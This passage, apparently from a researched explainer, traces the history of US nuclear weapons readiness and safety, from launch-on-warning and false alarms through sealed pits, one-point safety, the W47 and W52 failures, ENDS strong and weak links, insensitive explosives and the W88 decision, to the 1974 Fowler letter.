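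SAC did lose its visual check on the Thule radar when the flights ended. Satellites that could detect the heat of a missile launch filled much of this gap from the early 1970s. Bombers continued to stand alert on the ground, so some could still have escaped a sudden attack if the warning came in time. Ending the flights in 1961, before most of the missiles existed, would have been a much greater loss.

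Missiles on alert also had accidents. On 5 December 1964, three days before the fire at Bunker Hill, technicians were checking the electronics of an alert Minuteman near Vale, South Dakota. When they repeatedly removed and replaced a fuse, a small rocket near the top of the missile fired and knocked its 1.2-megaton warhead 75 feet to the bottom of the silo. The warhead did not detonate. The Air Force was ready to move it immediately, but a laboratory official advised waiting for experts. The experts feared that static electricity might cause a detonation during the recovery, and the team finally lifted the warhead out in a nylon cargo net.

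### Launch on warning

Minuteman missiles sat in fixed silos, so as Soviet missiles became more accurate in the 1970s, American planners worried that an attack might destroy most of the Minutemen before they could be launched. One answer was launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy warheads arrive. American officials usually speak of "launch under attack" and treat it as an option that the president may decline.

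A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 15 or less. Satellites can detect the launch within a minute or so, but radars can confirm it only once the missiles have climbed above the radars' horizon. Officers then have to assess the data and brief the president, and the crews need several minutes to carry out an order. That may leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. If the warning proves false, bombers can turn back, but ballistic missiles can't be recalled.

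False alarms are a serious problem because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years and that a real attack would come once in a thousand years. Over a thousand years there would be about 100 false alarms and one real one, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine, even if the system never missed an attack. A second, independent sensor helps a great deal. If it wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in a thousand, about nine out of ten confirmed alarms would be genuine. This improvement disappears if one fault can mislead both sensors.

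Ordinary faults caused false alarms in both the United States and the Soviet Union. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on the live displays of several American command centres as a large Soviet attack. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced warnings of incoming missiles, and Strategic Air Command crews started their bombers' engines. Both times, officers discovered the error by directly checking the satellite and radar data, which showed no attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more missiles.

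Defenders of the system can point out that people found the error in each of these cases, while critics can point out that there were only minutes to find it. Launch on warning relies on human checks working when officers are most afraid.

### The 1991 stand-down and alert today

President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert on 27 September 1991, along with the 450 Minuteman II missiles that the United States was due to retire under the START arms treaty. Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps for his bombers and 503 missiles a week later. The Soviet Union was falling apart and a planned surprise attack had become unlikely. SAC closed the following year.

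American bombers have not stood nuclear alert routinely since then, and their weapons stay in storage. A surprise attack could therefore destroy them on the ground, the danger that ground alert had addressed in 1957. The government accepts this risk because its submarines could still retaliate and it expects to see a crisis coming in time to load the bombers. In 2023, however, the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a bipartisan panel, recommended preparing to put part of the future bomber fleet on continuous alert.

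The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that about 2,100 warheads worldwide were on high alert on ballistic missiles in January 2025, nearly all of them American or Russian. Governments do not publish these totals, so the estimate is based on what outsiders know about each force.

| Country | Forces ready at short notice |
|---|---|
| United States | About 400 Minuteman III missiles with one warhead each, plus several submarines in their launch areas |
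| Russia | Silo-based and mobile missiles, and some submarines, with a total broadly comparable to the American one |
| China | Traditionally almost none, because it stored warheads apart from missiles, though it may now keep some on missiles in peacetime |
| Britain | One submarine always at sea, normally at several days' notice to fire |
| France | At least one submarine always at sea, with 16 missiles |

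The American share is roughly 720 to 900 warheads. Minuteman missiles carry 400, and submarines add between 320 and 500, assuming four or five are in position at one time, each with 20 missiles carrying four or five warheads apiece.

The Pentagon has reported that China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike" posture, a form of launch on warning, and has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields. If China adopts this posture fully, three countries instead of two will depend on warning systems in which a fault could be mistaken for an attack.

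New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads but did not regulate how quickly they could be launched, so its expiry does not in itself put more weapons on alert. However, each side can now put more warheads on missiles that are already on alert. About half of the American Minuteman missiles can carry up to three warheads each. Loading those fully would double the number of warheads in American silos from 400 to 800 without putting more missiles on alert. Outsiders would also find such a change harder to measure, because the treaty's data exchanges stopped in 2023 and there are no longer agreed limits to check against.

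### Should missiles come off alert?

People who want to take missiles off alert, or "de-alert" them, propose adding a physical step that takes hours or days to reverse. For example, maintenance crews could set a safety switch inside each silo so that nobody could launch the missile until a crew returned to reset it. The United States did this with the Minuteman II missiles in 1991. More drastic proposals would store the warheads away from the missiles.

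Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, was for years the best-known advocate of such steps. In 2007 the senior American statesmen George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn also called for changes that would give leaders more warning time. They worried about a launch in response to a false alarm, which a delay of even a few hours would almost certainly prevent. De-alerting would also make an unauthorised launch much harder, because a few people in a launch centre could no longer carry it out alone.

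The Obama administration considered and rejected de-alerting in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review. It argued that in a crisis, an enemy might attack before the United States had finished putting its missiles back on alert. Each government would also see the other sending crews to its silos and might conclude that war was coming. De-alerting is also difficult to verify, because a switch inside a silo is hard to inspect from outside and a submarine's readiness is even harder to check.

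Submarines weaken the argument about a race to restore alert. An enemy that destroyed every silo would still face retaliation from the sea, so it would gain little by striking while the missiles were off alert. Defenders of silo-based missiles reply that these force an enemy to use hundreds of warheads in any attempt to disarm the United States. Missiles that needed a day to launch would have the same effect, since the enemy would still have to destroy them.

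The case for keeping silo missiles on alert is strongest if the submarines might fail, because an enemy learns to find them or orders cannot reach them. Nobody outside the governments concerned can rule this out, and the possibility is a reason to keep a second force that can survive an attack. But missiles in known locations can survive a large, accurate attack only by leaving their silos before the warheads arrive, so they can serve as that second force only if a president is prepared to launch on warning. The Biden administration's 2022 review kept the missiles on alert while stating that the United States did not rely on launching under attack to make its response credible.

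Britain has gone further than the United States in lengthening the time to launch. Since 1998 its patrolling submarine has normally been at several days' notice to fire. The submarine is hard to find, so its crew can shorten that notice discreetly. To restore a lowered alert, American or Russian silo forces would have to send people to silos that an enemy is watching.

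## How did readiness change the warheads?

The first American atomic bombs were safe in storage because crews kept the nuclear core, a removable capsule of fissile material, in its own container away from the bomb's chemical explosive. The weapons physicist Ray Kidder explains in *Report to Congress* (1991) that between 1945 and 1951 a crew member inserted the capsule by hand on the way to the target, and removed it before landing if the crew aborted the mission. He calls a weapon without its capsule "absolutely nuclear safe".

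In several accidents, a bomb's chemical explosive detonated but could not cause a nuclear explosion, because the core was not in the bomb. Two of these accidents happened in 1950, when bombers carrying the weapons crashed near Lebanon, Ohio, and at Travis Air Force Base in California. *Nuclear Weapon Safety*, an October 1961 report by Sandia Corporation, which then ran the Sandia laboratory, lists both. It also describes a 1957 accident at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, in which a B-36 crew member touched an exposed release cable in the bomb bay and the bomb fell and exploded.

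Separation made the weapons slow to use. In the late 1940s, highly trained crews needed many hours of complicated work to prepare a bomb for a strike. Sandia Corporation thought this had suited the period, because the government expected plenty of warning before it needed its bombs and had so few that it cared most about each one working over the target.

Inserting the nuclear capsule by hand also required a person within reach of the bomb, which was impossible on a missile or on a bomb hanging outside an aircraft. From 1952, designers used an electric motor to move the capsule into place. This saved time and suited early missiles, but it weakened the protection because, as Donnell points out, an accident could now assemble the weapon by running the motor or crushing the parts together. Crews on alert also kept the capsule close to its final position. When a bomber caught fire at an overseas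 base in January 1958, the capsule was already in the insertion mechanism and melted there.

### Why the core became permanent

From 1957 the laboratories replaced these designs with sealed-pit weapons, which have the core built in permanently. These weapons left the factory ready to use, so a crew with 15 minutes' warning could use one without having to fetch a capsule, check a motor or spend an hour on assembly.

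According to Sandia Corporation, designers adopted the sealed pit "for reasons of nuclear efficiency", not to meet the demand for readiness. Donnell writes that the new weapons needed significantly less fissile material, so the government could make more warheads from the same stock of plutonium and uranium. At about the same time, the growing number of weapons was overwhelming the crews who maintained them, so the services wanted "wooden bombs", which could sit in storage like planks and need almost no attention. The services were also putting part of the stockpile on alert. The engineers wrote that these ideas arose for separate reasons and then "meshed together".

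Once bombers and missiles stood on alert, the services could hardly go back to separate cores, because an alert weapon had to be complete. Many older weapons with removable capsules were still in service in 1961. The Sandia engineers considered them very safe under the conditions for which they had been designed, but their main safety feature was useless on alert. Designers kept studying separable cores for decades. Kidder reports that no separable design had entered service since 1957, and that such weapons would be larger, heavier, more complicated and probably less robust and dependable.

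The drawback of the sealed pit was that every weapon was now complete, whether it was on a bomber, in a silo or on a truck. Designers could no longer rely on the absence of the core for safety. They had to prevent the firing system from working by accident and make sure that a fire or crash that set off the explosive directly would not cause a nuclear explosion. An accident was also much more likely to scatter plutonium, since it was always next to the explosive.

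### One-point safety

An implosion weapon's explosive must go off with precise timing to squeeze the core evenly from all sides. A bullet, a fire or a hard impact would normally set off the explosive at one point. The explosion would spread from there and push the core unevenly, so most of the energy would go into breaking the weapon apart. One-point safety requires the nuclear yield to stay negligible wherever the explosion starts. Designers counted a yield as significant if it exceeded the energy of four pounds of chemical explosive, but officials did not set a numerical limit on the probability of a significant yield until 1968.

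A sealed-pit weapon is not automatically one-point safe. Designers wanted small, light warheads that used little fissile material and still gave a large yield, so the core had to react strongly when the explosive squeezed it. It was difficult to make a core that did this in a proper detonation but hardly reacted in a lopsided one.

One-point safety was also difficult to test, because a weapon had to be safe wherever an explosion started and each test could try only one point. The designers therefore had to identify the worst point and set off the explosive there. They could choose wrongly, as happened with the B28, a hydrogen bomb that was about to enter service in 1958. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, a study by three senior Livermore officials, report that more than a third of the tests of its generation of triggers had been one-point safety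 tests. New analysis then showed that these had not covered the worst case.

The B28's problem affected readiness immediately. The government drastically slowed production and delivery, and Strategic Air Command put missions in Europe on hold at a time of high international tension. Scientists had data from an earlier nuclear test of a safer design, so they could switch production to that design. Without those data, Miller and colleagues write, the bomb would have stayed under "onerous operational restrictions". Sandia Corporation engineers drew a similar lesson in 1961. They accepted that giving up readiness was an easy way to gain safety, but thought that a safer weapon might also allow greater readiness, since commanders could keep it on alert with less risk.

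The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed the same month. Seven new American designs entered the stockpile during the moratorium. Their designers could still use calculations and experiments without a nuclear yield, but they could not run the full tests they would normally have used to settle doubts about a new warhead.

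Some of those doubts were justified. In 1961 Los Alamos scientists concluded that the first stage of the B43 bomb was not one-point safe under all conditions, and they needed a long series of tests to develop a version that was. Miller and colleagues list the same problem in four other Los Alamos designs, including the W59 warhead for the first Minuteman missiles. The moratorium had therefore left the government less certain about "never" while it was putting more complete weapons on alert.

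### The Polaris warhead

The W47, the warhead for the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile, Polaris, shows how a safety measure could undermine "always". At a Navy-sponsored study in the summer of 1956, the Livermore physicist Edward Teller said that a much lighter one-megaton warhead would be possible within five years. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, this was well beyond anything the laboratory had shown it could do. Livermore received the assignment in August 1957, with the first missiles due in 1963.

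Two months later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The defence secretary moved the date up to October 1960, which cut the time from about six years to three. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that weapons engineers of this period treated delivery dates as absolute requirements, and he knew of none they had missed. Such a rule makes it hard to delay a weapon because of a safety problem, and the laboratory had one with the W47.

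Before the moratorium, Livermore had not managed to make the warhead inherently one-point safe, meaning safe through the design of its nuclear parts alone. Naval Gazing, a website by an amateur naval historian, says that a safety test shortly before the moratorium yielded about 100 tons, but it gives no source. If the figure is right, that was about 50,000 times the four-pound limit. Miller and colleagues give no yield, but they confirm that the warhead was not inherently safe and that the moratorium prevented the tests Livermore needed to develop one that was.

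Livermore chose to add a mechanical safing device, a part that prevents a nuclear yield until the weapon arms itself. The Navy could then have its warhead on time, and the warhead would be one-point safe as long as the device stayed in its safe position. Livermore could have asked the Navy to wait, but nobody knew when testing would resume. If it had delivered the warhead unchanged, an accident aboard a submarine might have caused a nuclear explosion.

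The device also created a new way for the warhead to fail. If the device did not complete its movement when the weapon armed, the warhead would be a dud. Livermore had good reason to think this risk was small, because other weapons already used such devices successfully and the designers had "every confidence" in the W47.

The submarine *George Washington* left on the first Polaris patrol on 15 November 1960 with 16 armed missiles. In May 1962 another submarine, the *Ethan Allen*, fired a Polaris missile from the stockpile towards Christmas Island in the Pacific, and its warhead detonated as planned. This was good evidence that the whole sequence from launch to detonation could work, but a test of one warhead could not show how the others would behave after several more years at sea.

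Meanwhile, corrosion inside the warheads was damaging the safing mechanism. Technicians who examined samples from the stockpile found many in which the mechanism would not complete its arming movement. Miller and colleagues write that "a large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds and that the number was increasing with age, but they do not give a percentage. The often repeated claim that 75 per cent of the warheads of one version were defective in 1966 appears in encyclopaedia entries without a citation. The Livermore account is compatible with that figure, but also with a much lower one.

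The proportion of duds greatly affects how many targets a submarine can cover. Suppose that 75 per cent of warheads were duds, that the failures were independent and that everything else worked perfectly. A commander who wanted a 90 per cent chance of at least one detonation on a target would have to fire eight missiles at it, since 0.75⁸ is about 0.1. A submarine with 16 missiles could then cover two targets. If only 25 per cent were duds, two missiles per target would give a chance of about 94 per cent, and the submarine could cover eight targets.

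The Navy's ordinary measures of readiness would not have shown any of this, because the submarines went on patrol on schedule and their missiles were ready to launch. The Soviet Union presumably did not know about the corrosion either, so the duds may have done little harm to deterrence. They would have mattered in a war, when it would have been too late to replace them. Inspectors looking only for accident risks would have had no reason to worry about a stuck device, because it kept the warhead safe.

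Checking the device more often had its own risk, because an electrical check needs a circuit that runs into the weapon, and that circuit could also carry stray current. In 1961, the Sandia Corporation engineers had thought that monitoring a mechanical safing device could be worth this risk, but they advised designers to weigh the benefit against the risk each time and to consider visual checks instead. They wrote that in some cases the best solution was not to monitor at all.

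Livermore found no practical way to repair the mechanism, so it replaced the warhead's primary, the first stage that sets off the rest, with one known to be one-point safe without a device. It then carried out a nuclear test to certify the new combination. Naval Gazing dates the redesign to the late 1960s. The Navy then had a warhead that met both demands, several years after the original had gone to sea.

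### Was the safety device to blame?

The W47 failed because of a part included only for safety, so in a narrow sense the "never" requirement did undermine "always". But Livermore needed that part because it had a fixed delivery date and could not test an alternative. With another year of testing, it might have found the kind of inherently safe design it later developed before the first patrol. The demand for readiness set the deadline and was therefore partly responsible for the loss of readiness.

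The W52, a warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile, had a similar history. In 1959, when it was nearly ready for production, two accidents with its type of chemical explosive killed six people at Los Alamos. The laboratory switched to a safer, somewhat less energetic explosive. Because of the moratorium, the designers had to rely on calculations and non-nuclear experiments, and they were so confident in the results that they did not test the warhead immediately when testing resumed. It entered the stockpile in April 1962. When they did test it, it gave only a fraction of its expected yield, too little to be militarily acceptable. They redesigned it and successfully tested the new version within three months.

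Here too a safety improvement made a warhead unreliable, and a nuclear test revealed the fault. Miller and colleagues used both cases to argue that the United States had to continue testing. They were defending their laboratory's programme while Congress was considering tighter limits on it, and other specialists interpreted the same history differently. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* argues that the W47 and W52 had not been adequately tested before they entered the stockpile, so their problems are weak evidence about weapons that had been. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), Kidder similarly concluded that the problems of warheads deployed since 1958 had little if any relevance to the reliability of the stockpile in 1987.

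Both sides accept that the moratorium had kept the designers from running the tests they needed. They disagreed about whether the same thing could happen to a mature stockpile, which is a question about later policy. On either reading, much of the blame for the faults in the warheads of 1960 lies with fielding new designs before anyone had tested them properly.

The W47 would have been more reliable without its safing mechanism, but it would still have needed repairs. Its fissile material corroded as well as the mechanism, and one of its parts proved vulnerable to the effects of a nuclear-armed missile defence. Several other warheads gave much less than their expected yield as they aged, for reasons unrelated to safety devices.

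The W47 did not show that mechanical safing was a bad idea, since by 1991 other American weapons had used it successfully for more than 20 years. Unlike one-point safety, a mechanical device can also protect against the danger at Goldsboro, where the bomb's own firing system was running. Kidder therefore thought that a weapon with such a device could be safer than an inherently one-point safe weapon without one, and he wanted the government to reconsider its rule that all warheads had to be inherently safe.

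## How do the safety devices work, and what do they cost?

The rule that Kidder wanted to reconsider comes from a letter of 14 March 1968, less than two months after the Thule crash. Carl Walske, chairman of the Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee, sent it to the Atomic Energy Commission to set numerical safety limits, which engineers call the Walske criteria. The House Armed Services Committee panel reprinted them:

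- In normal storage and operation, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in 10⁹ (one in a billion) over a weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed 1 in 10⁶ (one in a million) per accident or exposure.
- If the chemical explosive detonates at any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed 1 in 10⁶.

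The limits for normal and abnormal conditions apply only until the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, which Walske equated with launch. They cover faulty or damaged parts, but not a rogue officer who sends the proper signals. Walske also required one-point safety to be inherent in the nuclear design, so designers could not rely on a mechanical device like the one in the W47.

A stockpile of 20,000 weapons that just met the limit for normal conditions would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of a detonation over their lifetimes. Thirty-two accidents, each at the limit for abnormal conditions, would carry a risk of about 1 in 31,000, so a few dozen accidents would be more dangerous than decades of storing the whole stockpile.

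Walske set no limit for scattering plutonium, and the panel found that there was still no limit in 1990. He also did not cover an accident that sets off the explosive at several points at once. Donnell reported in 2011 that designers had to evaluate this danger but still had no design requirement for it.

### Why tests cannot confirm the limits

By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, engineers would need three million simulated accidents without a failure to show that the risk is at most one in a million. To show that a weapon meets the limit for normal conditions, they would need three billion weapon lifetimes without a failure. Donnell adds that accident tests often destroy the hardware, and that the facilities to reproduce all the specified conditions do not exist.

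Engineers rely on calculations, which can mislead them. In the late 1980s, faster computers let the laboratories model a warhead's explosion in three dimensions instead of two. The new models showed that an accidental nuclear detonation was a greater risk for some warheads in the stockpile than the laboratories had believed. The House Armed Services Committee panel reported that the older models had been inadequate and in some cases misleading. The panel saw "nothing magic" in a figure such as one in a million, and cared more about whether engineers had good reason to believe that a weapon met it.

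Sandia responded by looking for a design that would be safe in accidents its engineers had not foreseen. Donnell calls this "assured safety". The weapon must keep out any energy that could fire it until the accident has permanently disabled it.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia developed this approach, called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), in 1972. *Reevaluating Nuclear Safety and Security in a Post 9/11 Era* (Brown and Booker, 2005) traces the need for it to the practice of storing weapons ready to fire. According to the House Armed Services Committee panel, the first weapon with ENDS was the B61-5 bomb in 1977, though some accounts give 1976. The design rests on three principles.

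Isolation means keeping energy away from the parts that can fire the weapon. Designers put these parts inside an "exclusion region", a space with metal walls that block stray current. Strong links cover its only openings. A strong link is a switch that blocks stray energy in an accident and lets the firing signal through only after receiving its own particular input. No barrier is perfect, so designers must also work out how much energy can leak in without danger.

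Incompatibility means choosing signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Wolfgang's example is 440-volt, three-phase power, which designers should avoid because commercial supplies commonly use it. The 28-volt signal for the arm/safe switch at Goldsboro had a similar weakness. In an ENDS weapon, one strong link responds to a coded pattern that an operator must supply. If such a pattern had 20 pulses, each long or short, a random sequence would match it about once in a million tries (1 in 2²⁰). But stray current isn't random. A loose wire knocking against a metal frame might send regular pulses, so the pattern also has to be irregular.

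The other strong link responds to the weapon's flight, for example the acceleration of a rocket or the spin of a shell. Designers use different inputs for the two links so that one cause is less likely to open both.

Inoperability means that a severe accident disables the weapon before destroying the barriers. Designers therefore include a weak link, an essential part built to fail before the barriers do, such as a capacitor that stores the electrical energy the detonators need. Brown and Booker explain that a failed weak link makes the weapon inoperable permanently, whereas a closed strong link does so only until the right signal arrives.

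### From one in a thousand to one in a million

Detailed analysis and tests give confidence that a single strong link will isolate the warhead in all but one accident in 1,000, according to the House Armed Services Committee panel. Two independent links in series should then both fail in only one accident in a million.

Wolfgang shows how a third barrier, an ordinary internal safety switch, helps to meet the limit for normal conditions. The switch also has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, which brings the product of the three probabilities to one in a billion. Engineers do not count on it in an accident because a crash may damage or bypass it.

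These products are valid only if the devices fail independently. In an accident like Goldsboro, the strong link for flight might open as designed, leaving only the strong link for human intent, with its 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, to keep the weapon safe. Donnell accepts that every design falls short in some respects of the perfection that "assured safety" implies.

### What happens in a fuel fire

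Fire threatens both strong links together. Wolfgang works through an accident in which a vehicle carrying a warhead brings down a power line and its fuel then catches fire:

1. The crash damages the ordinary safety switch, and current from the power line reaches the outside of the exclusion region.
2. The two strong links block the current, since neither has received its proper input. The weak link is still intact, so at this stage only the strong links prevent a detonation.
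3. The fire heats the warhead, and the weak link fails. If it is a capacitor, it can no longer store the energy for the detonators, even after it cools.
4. The strong links begin to soften, and engineers can no longer claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for either. Current may now get in, but the firing system lacks a part it cannot work without.

Engineers call this the "thermal race", and Wolfgang compares it to a steel lock and an ice cream bar in the same fire. The weak link must stop working well before the strong links do. Designers choose its materials for basic physical properties such as melting temperature, which engineers can measure without staging every possible fire.

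ENDS also places the strong and weak links in the same environment, so that they heat up together. Suppose a weak link fails at 200°C and the strong links at 500°C. If they were at opposite ends of the warhead and flames heated the strong links first, the strong links could fail while the weak link was still working at 150°C.

The panel called ENDS relatively simple and inexpensive. It does reduce reliability somewhat, because a defect in a strong link or the weak link could produce a dud. A fire at a base under attack might also disable a warhead that its crew still needed. The safety criteria allow this because they don't require a weapon to remain fully reliable after an accident.

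### Safer explosives and pits

Even with ENDS, a fire or crash can set off a weapon's chemical explosive directly. Insensitive high explosive (IHE), which entered the stockpile in 1979, is meant to reduce that danger. According to the House Armed Services Committee panel, conventional explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, while IHE needs 1,200 to 1,300. The panel put the shock pressure needed at about 20 kilobars for conventional explosive and 90 for IHE. A bomber that crashes on take-off would hit the ground at well over 100 miles an hour but far below 1,200.

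Preventing a detonation greatly reduces plutonium contamination. A detonation turns plutonium into particles small enough to lodge in the lungs, while a fire produces mostly larger ones. The panel estimated that a detonation could contaminate roughly 100 square kilometres downwind and a fire about one. Cleaning up the larger area would cost half a billion dollars or more, according to published estimates.

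A fire-resistant pit reduces the danger further because it can hold molten plutonium for several hours in an aircraft fuel fire, at about 1,000°C. It may fail in burning missile propellant, which is much hotter, and it will fail if the explosive around it detonates. The panel therefore thought such pits were useful mainly in weapons that also had IHE.

Insensitive high explosive (IHE) has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive. A warhead that needed 30 pounds of conventional explosive would need about 45 pounds of IHE, and more room to hold it. Nuclear artillery shells had to fit gun barrels 155 millimetres or 8 inches wide, and designers judged that IHE would not fit. Aircraft bombs usually have more space, and the panel wanted all of them to have both IHE and fire-resistant pits.

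IHE can also save time and money in the factory. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that makes the warheads, described this in its report to Congress, *W78 Replacement Program (W87-1)* (2018). At the Pantex plant in Texas, workers must handle conventional explosive in special cells, built to collapse and contain a blast, and only one weapon can be in a cell at a time. They can work on several IHE weapons in an ordinary bay, which NNSA thought might double the rate of work. This safety measure also helps readiness, because a faster plant can repair or replace warheads sooner.

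NNSA's report estimated that the W87-1, a new missile warhead with insensitive high explosive (IHE), would cost $8.6 billion to $14.8 billion, and that refurbishing the existing W78 while keeping its conventional explosive would cost $8.5 billion to $14.3 billion. The comparison favours the new warhead because its estimate leaves out the cost of making new plutonium pits. NNSA was also arguing for that warhead at the time. The small difference is therefore weak evidence that IHE adds little to a warhead's cost, even where a missile has room for it.

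### The Trident II decision

In 1983 the Defense and Energy departments agreed to use insensitive high explosive (IHE) in new weapons unless system design and operational requirements made conventional explosive necessary. That year the government chose conventional explosive for the W88, the Navy's warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. The missile's third stage also used a class 1.1 propellant, which can detonate. A class 1.3 propellant catches fire about as easily but is very hard, perhaps impossible, to detonate.

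The House Armed Services Committee panel set out what the safer choices would have cost:

| Safer choice | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| IHE, with the same range and eight warheads | A modestly lower yield for each warhead |
| IHE, with the same yield and eight warheads | Perhaps 10 per cent of maximum range |
| IHE, with the same range and yield | One warhead, leaving seven |
| Class 1.3 propellant in the third stage | 100 to 150 nautical miles, under 4 per cent of maximum range |

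The first three rows are alternatives, so the Navy would have had to accept only one of them to get IHE.

The Navy wanted the missile to reach its maximum range with all eight W88s aboard. A longer range lets a submarine patrol a larger area of ocean, where it is harder to find, or reach more targets from the same place. If coastlines are ignored, the area from which a missile can reach a given target grows roughly with the square of its range, so a 10 per cent cut in range would have shrunk the patrol area by about 19 per cent, and a 4 per cent cut by about 8 per cent. Removing one warhead per missile would have left a submarine of the time, which carried 24 missiles, with 168 warheads instead of 192.

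The other reason was a technical judgement that IHE would add almost no safety on a submarine. The Navy handled its missiles at isolated bases and then took them to sea, away from the runway accidents and fuel fires that threatened bombs on aircraft. This was a reasonable argument about the risk to the public, but isolation does less to protect the warhead itself, and the missile's layout created another danger.

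The designers arranged the warheads in a circle around the third-stage motor, instead of on top of it, so that three rocket stages would fit into a submarine's launch tube. If a crew dropped a missile while loading it and the motor detonated, fragments could hit the warheads from the side. The panel worried that several impacts at once might set off the conventional explosive and scatter plutonium, or even produce a nuclear yield equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT. A one-point safety test would not rule this out, because it covers only explosions that start at a single point.

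The panel said that nobody had enough data for a credible estimate of the W88's risk, and it did not conclude that the warhead was unsafe. It called for an urgent review of whether to continue production or redesign the missile. The Navy normally loaded missiles with their warheads already attached. The panel pointed out that crews could avoid this loading accident by attaching the warheads after the missile was in its tube.

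The panel expected arms treaties to reduce the number of warheads on each missile, in which case a Trident II with all the safety features might fly further than the existing one. Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety: The case of Trident*, agreed that the changes would have only a minor effect on operations, especially with fewer warheads per missile. They estimated that the changes would cost several billion dollars and require a small number of nuclear tests. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, so by then the tests may have been harder to obtain than the money.

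Others thought the remaining safety gains were too small to pursue. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995), the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the weapons programme, argued that American weapons were already at or near the practical limit of safety. The group suspected the Energy Department of using safety to win support for its laboratories.

### The W88 today

The W88 still contains conventional explosive rather than IHE. In 2015 the Nuclear Weapons Council added replacement of the explosive to a refurbishment already under way, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead. NNSA (2025) describes the replacement as a refresh of the conventional explosive. The refurbishment also gave the W88 a new arming, fuzing and firing assembly and a connector that protects it from lightning. Workers finished the last unit in November 2025, and the modernised warhead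 is now fully in the stockpile, according to Seapower's *As W88 Warhead production ends, Sandia looks to next phase* (2026).

NNSA found that the added mass and volume of IHE would be difficult to fit inside the W78's existing aeroshell, the casing that protects a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere. The W88 probably has a similar problem. From 2013 NNSA planned to replace both with one warhead for use on land and at sea, but the government dropped that plan in 2018, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Warhead Costs Rise*.

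The land-based half of the plan became the W87-1, and the Defense and Energy departments now require it to use IHE. The warhead will have a larger aeroshell on the missile due to replace Minuteman III, which gives designers the space that the W78 lacked. NNSA's *W87-1 Modification Program* (2019) says the design uses a previously tested nuclear component, which avoids the need for new nuclear tests.

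NNSA expects the first W93, a new submarine warhead, in the early to mid-2030s. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank that supports the programme, argues that the warhead's designers no longer have to choose between military performance and safety. Even if that is true, it does not establish which explosive they will use.

The range requirement that decided the matter in 1983 is less pressing now, because Trident II missiles usually carry four or five warheads instead of eight and so have some range to spare. But New START has ended, so the Navy is free to load more warheads again, and a heavier warhead would then reduce the missile's range, as it would have in 1983.

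The Navy has also kept the detonable propellant. In Seapower's *Navy Strategic Systems Director Praises Trident Missiles Motor Reliability*, Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who ran the Trident programme, said that nobody else used it and that he saw "no need to change that". He said all five Trident missiles launched in the previous 12 months had flown as intended, one of them on motors almost 27 years old. The flights are good evidence that the propellant is reliable, but they do not show how it would behave if a crew dropped a missile.

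## Why did known safety fixes take so long?

Sandia had developed Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS) by 1972, but at the start of 1990 only 52 per cent of American nuclear weapons had it, according to the House Armed Services Committee panel. Only 25 per cent had insensitive high explosive (IHE). The share with ENDS had grown by about four percentage points a year since 1977. At that rate, some weapons would still have lacked it in 2001.

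Of the weapons without ENDS, the W69 worried the panel most. It was the warhead of a short-range missile called the SRAM-A, which SAC's bombers carried on ground alert. The SRAM-A entered service in 1972. Sandia's engineers began raising concerns about such weapons in 1974, but the SRAM-A stayed on alert until June 1990.

Much of what outsiders know about the delay comes from Stevens, who led the development of ENDS and managed Sandia's nuclear safety department. He was a party to the dispute and admits that his account is opinionated.

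### The Fowler letter

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He reviewed how weapons already in service would behave in a fire or crash, and by the end of the year concluded that those carried by aircraft posed a high risk. He proposed refitting four types of older bomb with ENDS. Glenn Fowler, the vice president he reported to, agreed.

Sandia had invented the remedy, but its senior managers were the first to reject the refit proposal, on 1 February 1974. Two other vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, led the opposition. They argued that a refit would suggest that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would do more good in research.

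In April, Fowler and Peurifoy took the idea to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the weapons programme at the Atomic Energy Commission. Graves and his staff listened but offered no support, so the two men decided to put their concerns on the official record in a letter. Charlie Burks, a Sandia manager, drafted it, and Fowler sent it to Graves on 15 November 1974.

Fowler recommended a programme, running from 1975 to 1985, to retire or refit seven types of weapon and replace four others with new designs that had modern safety devices. He also wanted the Commission to warn the secretary of defense about the danger of keeping the older weapons on alert in the meantime, and to recommend limiting such alerts to missions that national security absolutely required.

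This request affected readiness immediately, while a refit could wait for the next budget. It also meant that officials could no longer say nobody had warned them. Some people at the Pentagon called the document the "Halloween letter" because it supposedly shocked Don Cotter, chairman of the Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee, who had previously worked at Sandia.

### The burned boards

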